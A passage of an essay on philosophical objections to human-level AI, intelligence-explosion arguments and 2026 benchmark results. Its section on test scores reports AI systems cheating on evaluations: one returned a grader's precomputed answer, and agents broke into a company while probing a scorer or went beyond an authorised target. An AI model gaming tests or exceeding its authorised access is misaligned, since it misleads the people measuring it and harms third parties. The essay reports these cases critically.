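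Aaronson allows that a follower of Hofstadter could say a strange loop emerges during training, but he doubts that anyone who had not grown up on Hofstadter's book would find the idea useful. He thinks the question of consciousness is still open, and that either Hofstadter or Penrose could turn out to be right. A model's fluency about itself also does not show that it can observe its own workings. When one of Aaronson's readers asked a model why it had slipped a Russian word into a reply, it plausibly explained how multilingual models confuse words with similar meanings. It could have learned that explanation from its training text, just as a person who blames a "Freudian slip" is usually repeating something they have read.

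### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle asked his readers to imagine a man who speaks only English, shut in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a detailed rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes out the shapes it specifies, which are excellent answers, but he has no idea what any of it means. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. He concluded that running the right program is never enough for understanding.

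The most common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand a word of Chinese. This answer is less decisive than it looks. Suppose someone asks the man in Chinese about his childhood, and the rules lead him to write fondly about growing up in Beijing, where he has never been. Asked in English, he says he grew up in Leeds. Arguably, his head now contains two sets of memories and opinions, and he is reporting on only one of them.

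The scale of the calculation is another reason to distrust the intuition. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion steps of arithmetic to produce each word or fragment of a word. At one step a second, the man would need more than 6,000 years to write the first one. Most people picture someone leafing through a phrase book, and it's not clear that their intuition about that case tells them much about a calculation this long. This doesn't prove Searle wrong, because a very long calculation might involve no more understanding than a short one.

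The philosopher Ned Block described an even simpler machine in 1981. Its programmers have stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length, and it just looks up what to say next. It would pass Turing's test for that long, yet it seems to have no intelligence at all. Nobody could build it, because even if the interrogator had only 1,000 options at each turn, 20 turns would require 10^60 entries, billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. Block's machine shows that good conversation does not logically guarantee intelligence, but any machine people could actually build might still need intelligence to converse well.

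Both thought experiments attack the premise that an emulated brain would be a genuine AI. Chalmers believes that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have a mind. In his argument, however, he avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. He points out that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

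Searle stipulates that the answers coming out of the Chinese room are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument does not suggest that computers will perform badly or show that one could never replace a translator. If the argument works, it matters because a machine without understanding might have no claim to be treated well, and its discoveries might not count as anyone's insight. Searle thought that brains were machines and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think, so he did not limit understanding to living things.

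### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that experts don't work by following rules. A good driver sees at once that a child is too near the kerb and brakes without consulting a list of principles. She can do this because she has a body, a practised feel for the car and a lifetime of dealing with the world. Writing all this down as rules leads to a regress, because each rule needs further rules about when it applies, and there is no obvious place to stop.

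If Dreyfus's argument is right, programs built from explicit rules should do well in narrow, well-defined domains and get stuck elsewhere. This was a good prediction, because Deep Blue could win at chess with hand-written criteria, but machines had to learn before they could win at Go.

The success of learning is also why the prediction no longer counts against AI. As Chalmers notes, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be another kind of mechanism, such as a network that does not manipulate symbols according to rules. Today's disputed systems are roughly that kind of network. Dreyfus was largely right about the flaws in the AI of his time, but developers have since largely stopped building AI on such rules.

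Dreyfus's claims about the body have a more mixed record. If judging what is relevant requires a body, a system that has only ever processed text should keep misjudging what matters in ordinary conversation. But language models can explain a joke or work out what a vague request means, so it seems that much of what people learn through their bodies also gets into what they write. His claims fit physical skill better, as in LeCun's complaint about self-driving cars, which have had far more practice than any teenager. Dreyfus's argument explains why a text-only system might drive badly, but it doesn't show that a machine with sensors and limbs must, because a robot also has a body and can learn by trying things.

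### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the more sweeping claim that no machine will ever achieve human-level general intelligence. They are strict materialists, and their objection is that nobody will ever have the right model of the brain, not that the brain does anything a computer with that model couldn't reproduce. The brain is a complex system in their technical sense, meaning that it evolves, constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, and never settles into a stable set of possible states. They hold that mathematics can describe such systems only partially and for limited purposes. An exact simulation of a brain would need the equations and starting state for about 10^26 interacting particles and for the brain's environment, and no one can measure all that.

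This is a direct objection to the premise that people will be able to emulate the brain, and it is quite persuasive against an exact, particle-by-particle copy. But Chalmers's argument requires only that the emulation behave roughly as the brain does. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that a partial model could achieve even this, because drugs and diseases that disturb part of the brain's functioning can badly damage thought. But brains also tolerate a lot of variation. No two are wired alike, and each loses cells throughout life. How much detail an emulation could leave out is a question for neuroscience, and Landgrebe and Smith do not answer it.

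Landgrebe and Smith add that a perfect simulation of one brain would merely trace one path that a complex system might take, and could not predict an open environment. That may be true, but humans can't predict an open environment either. A simulated lawyer who followed one path through life, giving good advice along the way, would be exactly what proponents of the emulation argument claim is possible.

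The more technical part of their case depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a huge crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a player who started with $100 and won half the time has about 52 cents, while the expected wealth is over $13,000 because a few players have become very rich.

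Machine learning is normally guaranteed to perform well only if future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is not ergodic, so future cases will always come from a different distribution and the guarantee will never hold.

This argument has two gaps. First, the gamble is not ergodic, but its odds are the same in every round, so a program could learn them from past rounds and work out that it should not stake everything each time. Landgrebe and Smith fairly warn that the example is much simpler than real complex systems, but then the difficulty comes from unpredictable change, which non-ergodicity alone doesn't imply. Second, a machine without a guarantee of success is not bound to fail. People have no guarantee that their experience will prepare them for tomorrow, and they usually cope. Landgrebe and Smith say so themselves,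 and define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond well to new situations without preparation. If one physical system can do this, they need to explain why no artificial one could. Evolution produced the brain without a model of it, so it is not enough to say that nobody can write one down.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on tests that developers keep secret and constantly renew, because they think a machine can't handle a sequence of words that its training data did not contain. Taken literally, this looks false. The AI results that De Toffoli and Duede describe began in May 2026 with the disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture, and no training text could have contained a disproof that nobody had found. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has explicit rules, and that their argument concerns open-ended activities such as dialogue. That would make their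 prediction much narrower and concede mathematics, which many people regard as the highest form of human thought.

Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case when they criticise benchmarks. They cite OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. On a newer test designed to prevent this, leading models initially scored about 23%, compared with over 70% for similar models on the old test, although the new tasks are also harder. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such results can't show human-level AI to be impossible. The results show that a high score may be misleading, which people who reject the impossibility thesis can also accept.

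### Learning human behaviour from examples

The most mathematical objection comes from cognitive scientists and computer scientists who believe that thinking may well be computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that a program with human-like behaviour could exist, but they claim to prove that no one could find it by learning from examples of human behaviour, because the search would take far too long.

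They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, and give her generous conditions:

- She can collect as many examples as she likes of a situation paired with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors.
- She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that behaves as required exists, and it fits in her computer's memory.
- She only has to succeed with some small but non-negligible probability, and her program only has to be slightly better than chance at choosing human-like behaviour.

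Chance here means choosing a response at random. If there are 100 possible responses to a situation and people might give any of five of them, a random choice is human-like 5% of the time. The program has to beat 5% by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations get more complex. If n is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation, a margin of 1/n would be enough. With that margin, for n = 1,000, the program would need to give a human-like response 5.1% of the time.

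The theorem is that even this is intractable. A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². For n = 100, n² is 10,000 steps, which a computer can do almost instantly. An intractable problem might take 2^n steps, which for n = 100 is about 10^30. At a billion steps a second, that would take about 40 trillion years.

The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle that computer scientists already know to be intractable. The solver receives strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide which of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", then test the resulting program on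 new strings. If the program did better than chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, there almost certainly isn't one. That would solve the puzzle quickly. Since no one can solve it quickly, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the method can't exist.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the mistake in this last step. The strings in the puzzle can follow almost any pattern and needn't resemble human behaviour, so Dr. Ingenia's method might work well on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle without contradiction. The proof shows only that no method can quickly learn *every* pattern that looks learnable, which computer scientists already knew.

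Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the theorem with "the correct labels for a collection of photographs". The same proof would then show that no computer can learn to label the photographs in the ImageNet collection, which computers learned to do years ago. The proof would also apply to telling bright pictures from dark ones.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can exploit. Someone playing chess makes legal moves, and someone writing English mostly follows its grammar. Defenders of the theorem could answer that people can carry out any procedure with pencil and paper, so human behaviour includes patterns as hard as any in the puzzle. Guerzhoy doubts that this reply works. The procedure may be easy to learn if the examples include the intermediate steps written on the paper. Without those steps, the task may be impossible, but for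 uninteresting reasons. For instance, no one could learn to predict a person's coded messages without the secret key, but that's hardly a failure to match human intelligence.

The theorem also assumes, roughly, that some problems with easily checked solutions can't be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that critics of AI who believe in a purely physical world should be uneasy about relying on it. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, then either the assumption is false or the Earth was almost unimaginably lucky. This evolutionary argument doesn't rule out such luck, but it shows that anyone who believes in intractability is relying on luck.

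Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that AI systems of the next few decades will be "decoys", wrong in exponentially many situations and unable to meet even the theorem's low standard. But language models learn to predict what a person wrote next, and they do this far better than chance. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so no finite set of successes could refute it, but the claim that every current system falls short needs evidence of its own. Van Rooij and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. This is sensible advice for experimenters, but if it were used as a rule for interpreting results, no evidence could count against the claim.

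Even a corrected theorem would leave open whether machines could surpass people, because Dr. Ingenia's program has to do what people do. A system that plays chess or proves theorems needs only to find good moves or valid proofs. Developers now train models partly by rewarding correct answers, whether or not a person would have reached them the same way. Van Rooij and colleagues have a much stronger case when they deny that human-level AI is inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees that no one has proved that it is.

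### What each objection would leave possible

Some of the objections, if correct, would show that a machine could not match human performance. Others would show that a machine could not have a mind, or only that a particular method of building such a machine would fail.

| Objection | Bears on | What would still be possible if it were right |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | Performance, in mathematics | On Penrose's version, a thinking device that uses the brain's own physics |
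| Searle | Mind | A computer that outperforms people at everything and understands nothing |
| Dreyfus | Method | Neural networks, perhaps with robot bodies |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Performance, in open-ended settings | Machines that surpass people in subjects with explicit rules |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Method | Machines that surpass people without learning to imitate them |

None of the arguments that machines cannot match human performance comes close to a proof. Lucas's depends on people knowing that they are consistent, and Landgrebe and Smith's depends on assuming that machines will fail because their success isn't guaranteed. Searle's objection is stronger because no test of performance could refute it, but for the same reason it gives people no grounds to worry less about losing their jobs to machines.

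Guerzhoy sorts objections to language models by the alleged obstacle. Human-level language might be impossible to compute, too slow to compute, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, too complicated for the network to represent, or not a matter of computation at all. He finds that many objections that seem to be about what machines can never do are really about what they can learn from the available data. Such objections may well be true of a given method, but they depend on how much data there is and how well the method suits it, and developers can change both.

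The failure of these objections does not prove that anyone will build human-level AI. The brain could be a machine and still be too intricate to emulate, and every other method could be too slow or too expensive. Guerzhoy suspects that if a system with human-level language ever appears, it will appear before anyone has proved it possible.

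## Whether matching would lead to surpassing

A machine that matched people at every kind of thinking would almost certainly surpass them at some. Current AI systems have uneven abilities, as GPT-5's scores showed. If developers keep improving such a system until its worst ability reaches human level, its best abilities will probably be far above that level.

A machine that matched human thinking could go on to surpass it. Running on computers would itself give the machine some advantages, and it might also be able to design better machines.

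### Speed and copying

Chalmers treats speed as separate from intelligence. An emulation of a tax lawyer that ran 100 times faster than her brain would give no better advice than she does, but it would do a year of her work in less than four days. It could also search every tax case ever decided.

Copying may matter more, because developers can train a model once and run as many copies as they have chips for, while every new lawyer has to learn the law from scratch. If further training gives one copy a new skill, developers can pass it on to the others by copying the weights. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others published a paper on what copying could do for AI research. According to GovAI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people work on the most advanced systems, and automation could add the equivalent of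 millions more.

A million copies of an AI system are less useful than a million different researchers, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Still, speed and copying could be enough for a human-level system to outproduce any individual, and perhaps any team, even if it never had an idea that a person couldn't have had with more time.

### Good's argument and the premise it needs

The claim that self-improvement would take machines much further comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). In outline:

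1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". But the step from 3 to 4 needs more support. If people built the first machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design something better than itself. This gives one improvement, and perhaps a second and a third, but each could be smaller than the last.

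Chalmers filled in the missing steps. He used "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

He calls the second the extension premise, and he defends it by arguing that people will produce human-level AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce cleverer children. Emulating a brain more accurately also only gives a more accurate copy of the same brain. Machine learning looks extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The case for its extendibility is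 more convincing in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers that no person has thought of, than in subjects where a model has little to learn from except human writing and judgement.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Chalmers calls the amplification premise. This premise relies on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Each generation can then improve on itself by at least the same percentage as the one before. If every generation is 10% better than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times better than the starting point. But if the gains start at 10% and halve each time, the total improvement never gets much above 21%.

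In the halving case there would be no explosion, but the machines would still end up about 21% above where they started. Machines could therefore surpass people even if the proportionality thesis is false.

The thesis also doesn't specify how long a generation takes. At six months each, 49 generations would take more than 24 years. Chalmers discusses a separate "speed explosion", in which AIs design faster processors and then run on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, the infinite series adds up to four years. This works only if everything involved gets faster, including the factories that make the chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* therefore treats the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity as a separate variable.

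### How returns decide the outcome

A simple equation shows how much depends on returns:

dA/dt = c × A^φ

Here A is how good AI is, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, and c is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much easier or harder further progress gets as A rises. One possible measure of A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same performance with half the computation. By one such measure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms between 2019 and 2026 made training a model as good as GPT-2, an early language model, 700 times faster.

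Suppose that A starts at 1 and is initially improving by 10% a year:

| φ | Kind of growth | After 2 years | After 9 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Polynomial | 1.21 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.22 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 1.25 | 10 | Infinite since year 10 |

When φ is below 1, progress never stops, but the percentage growth rate keeps falling. When φ equals 1, A grows by the same percentage every year, as the proportionality thesis implies if all generations take equally long. When φ is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and A becomes infinite on a particular date.

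Nothing physical becomes infinite, so in the last case the equation must fail at some point. A well-known 1960 model of this kind implied that the world's population would be infinite by 2026. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites it to warn against projecting a growth spurt into the future. The table also shows that the three cases are almost indistinguishable after two years. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall in AI progress unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, but on this model a few years without flattening would be weak evidence against a stall.

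### Do ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad argues that φ is probably too low for an explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the easy fish first and the remaining ones are harder to catch. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and chips kept improving at the usual pace only because companies spent far more on research.

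Chalmers expects that a 10% increase in ability would produce a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation. His evidence is that a relatively small advantage in ability over an average person allowed Turing to invent the computer, while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad has two good replies. The first is that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. The second is that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example doesn't show that intelligence and design ability rise together.

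But the history of drugs and chips may be a poor guide to AI in one respect, because better AI can do some of the work of improving AI, while a better drug doesn't discover the next drug. Thorstad answers that ideas run out because of the nature of the problem, whoever is working on it. That is true, but if each advance adds to the capacity for research, the pace of progress might still increase for quite a while.

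Cunningham and colleagues separate these two effects in their basic model, where φ is the sum of a direct effect, in which existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find, and a loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. If the direct effect contributes 0.4 and the loop 0.5, φ is 0.9 and the acceleration fades. If the loop's contribution rises to 0.7, φ is 1.1 and progress speeds up without any more researchers or chips. So diminishing returns in the ordinary sense don't rule out an explosion, but the loop has to be strong enough to overcome them.

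### The parts that nobody can speed up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days of the work ten times faster. The project then takes 28 days, 8 for the AI's part and 20 for the rest, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never be more than five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

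Human review already seems to have become the slowest step at Anthropic as Claude has written more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Experiments may be a harder obstacle to overcome. Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and a million automated researchers would have to share the chips available for this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models, and the rest went to experiments and other preliminary work.

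Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that friction grows as companies put more agents on a problem, because more of the work is repeated or wasted. It predicts large changes within a few years, but also that progress will look in retrospect closer to linear than exponential.

Bottlenecks can ease, though. If AI took over half of the remaining 20 days, the limit would rise from five times faster to ten. Good researchers might also need fewer experiments because they choose them better. Nobody knows how far labour can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure this and describe it as inconclusive. Companies can also use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips, but they have to wait for the chips to be built.

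The September paper defines an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less. To fit five years of progress into six months, research has to go ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, this is possible only if less than 10% of the process stays at its old pace. Almost all of AI research, including the experiments, would therefore have to speed up, so automating most of it would not be enough.

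### Which ability would explode?

Chollet rejects the idea of a universal scale of intelligence, and without one it is hard to say what "10% more intelligent" means. Chalmers tries to avoid relying on such a scale. His argument requires only an ability, such as programming, that helps systems build successors with more of the same ability, and a link between that ability and others people care about. Programming ability might then increase explosively, and scientific reasoning might increase with it. He admits that it is an open question how strongly such abilities are linked, and that the case is less plausible for happiness than for science.

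Cunningham and colleagues include this problem in their model by separating "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Progress in narrow abilities could accelerate on its own. The researchers suggest that this acceleration might cover tasks with easily checked answers, including much of mathematics and programming, while other work lags far behind. AI systems would then be far better than people at AI research but perhaps no better at running a school.

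The choice of scale also weakens one of Thorstad's objections. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But those ratings are logarithmic. On the usual chess scale, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds, and neither measure is more correct than the other. Cunningham and colleagues largely avoid this problem because the strength of their loop depends on how much research the resulting systems get done, whatever scale is used for capabilities. Companies could in principle measure that research.

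### What the companies' figures show

The best-known figures on AI doing AI research come from companies that sell AI. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic acknowledged in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that its own models had produced the ratings behind this figure.

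OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

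Public tests show the same trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is much easier than deciding which results are worth pursuing, and Anthropic writes that AI cannot yet design its own successor and that reaching that point is not inevitable.

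None of this has set off an explosion in the pace of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, said AI had significantly sped up its research but did not believe AI had yet doubled its pace. This is roughly what Amdahl's law would predict. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the remaining 74%, so the true figure could well be higher, but AI would have to save half the total time to double the pace.

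Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three numbers, and the product has to exceed 1:

- **The return to research.** They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, which gives a return of 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
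- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much more productive each extra point makes AI research.

Each point has to raise productivity by at least 15% for the product to reach 1, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. They estimate that each point raises it by around 9%, which makes the product about 0.6. On these numbers, AI is speeding up its own development, but the acceleration would fade if companies stopped adding people and chips. They also find that the loop has been getting stronger.

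The estimate is fragile because both numbers are uncertain. The 9% rests on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which range from 1.4 times the normal rate in one survey to about four times in an Anthropic document. The threshold is no firmer. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which would make the loop already strong enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. In a 2026 staff note for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

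The September paper expresses more concern. Its authors also include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, both of whom signed in a personal capacity. GovAI writes that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, the authors accept that limited hardware, the difficulty of full automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. The paper's automation figures are the ones Anthropic and OpenAI published, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

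Surpassing people also requires much less than an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's objections concern machines that become many times more intelligent than humans, and he allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond existing knowledge. A machine that can already do the work of a translator or a mathematician may need only a small advance to surpass them.

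## How close current systems are, by tests and by forecasts

A common argument that machines are about to match human thinking has three premises:

1. AI systems already match or beat people on hard tests of thinking.
2. Those tests measure how well a system thinks.
3. Scores will keep rising as they have for several years.

If all three are true, systems that match people in all areas should arrive soon. Critics used to focus on the scores themselves, but that became difficult during 2026, and most now dispute what the scores mean or how long the progress can last.

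### Scores on hard tests

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to be easy for people and hard for machines. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. AI systems had almost mastered the original version by July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder rules. Its designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts, and the average person they tested got about 60% right. In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

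ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to try things, work out the goal, and reach it in as few moves as possible. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its human baseline is the median number of moves among those who finished a level. This leaves out everyone who gave up, so if anything it overstates how well people do. At the test's release in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. Six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new flagship model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in a more generous one, where it also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

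ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing far more moves than people, even in games they could solve. This was a prediction about learning efficiency, which Chollet regards as the core of intelligence, and it was wrong. But the move count reflects only what a player learns during the game, not Astra's training, which used vastly more text than any of the 500 people had read. Astra's 99.9% run also cost about $19,000, while the human players earned roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

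FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Most mathematicians would struggle with problems outside their own field, so the natural comparison is with specialists. When the tier opened in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 98%, or 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected version. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the test, then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

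Humanity's Last Exam (2025) has 2,500 expert questions on subjects from ancient inscriptions to hummingbird anatomy. It excludes questions that the leading models of the time could answer, which partly explains why early scores were below 10%. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 48.4% without tools in February 2026, according to Google. The exam has no useful human baseline, because nobody is an expert in more than a few of its subjects.

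METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, and records how long the people take. It then estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023), about 3.6 hours for GPT-5 (2025) and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. By recent estimates, time horizons are doubling about every four months.

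METR considered values above 16 hours unreliable because its collection had too few tasks that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

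The premise that AI systems match or beat people is close to true on these tests. The best systems do better than a typical adult at unfamiliar puzzles and better than most specialists at mathematics problems with checkable answers.

### What the scores measure

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from two harnesses, the programs that show a model the game and pass on its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that this was 34 points higher than Astra's score at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

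In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Many news reports instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which was unfair because Astra got that score in a different harness. OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, since a human player remembers what she was thinking one move ago. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games even in the Standard harness, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI in either setup. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

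Tests can also contain mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. FutureHouse, a research organisation, found in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it checked in Humanity's Last Exam. Such errors usually make a good system look worse, because it loses marks for correct answers. They also make very high scores suspicious. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score about 90%, and one that scores 97% probably had access to the key.

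Some AI systems cheat on tests. In 2025 METR reported that when OpenAI's o3 was asked to make a program run faster, it found the correct answer that the grading software had already computed and returned that. METR caught o3 cheating in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks. METR can count the cheating it detects as failure, but any it misses will inflate the score. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and METR concluded that they were apparently trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI built a new test in response and reported that Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Still, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged that Astra's November successor was very good at producing what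 an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted.

METR's time horizon has further weaknesses. *How to game the METR plot* observes that only 14 tasks covered one important range of task lengths, and that public descriptions reveal what kinds of tasks they were, so a developer could train a model on similar ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample.

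The estimates also change when METR changes its methods. In January, METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. In March, it corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent results by up to 20%. Even large measurement errors like these have a small effect on forecasts. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 55% error shifts the date it reaches any given length by about two and a half months.

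### Half the time, or nearly always

How reliable the system has to be makes a much bigger difference. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate but only about 4 hours at 80%. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, and a curve through those two points has a simple formula:

chance of success = 16 ÷ (16 + length of the task in hours)

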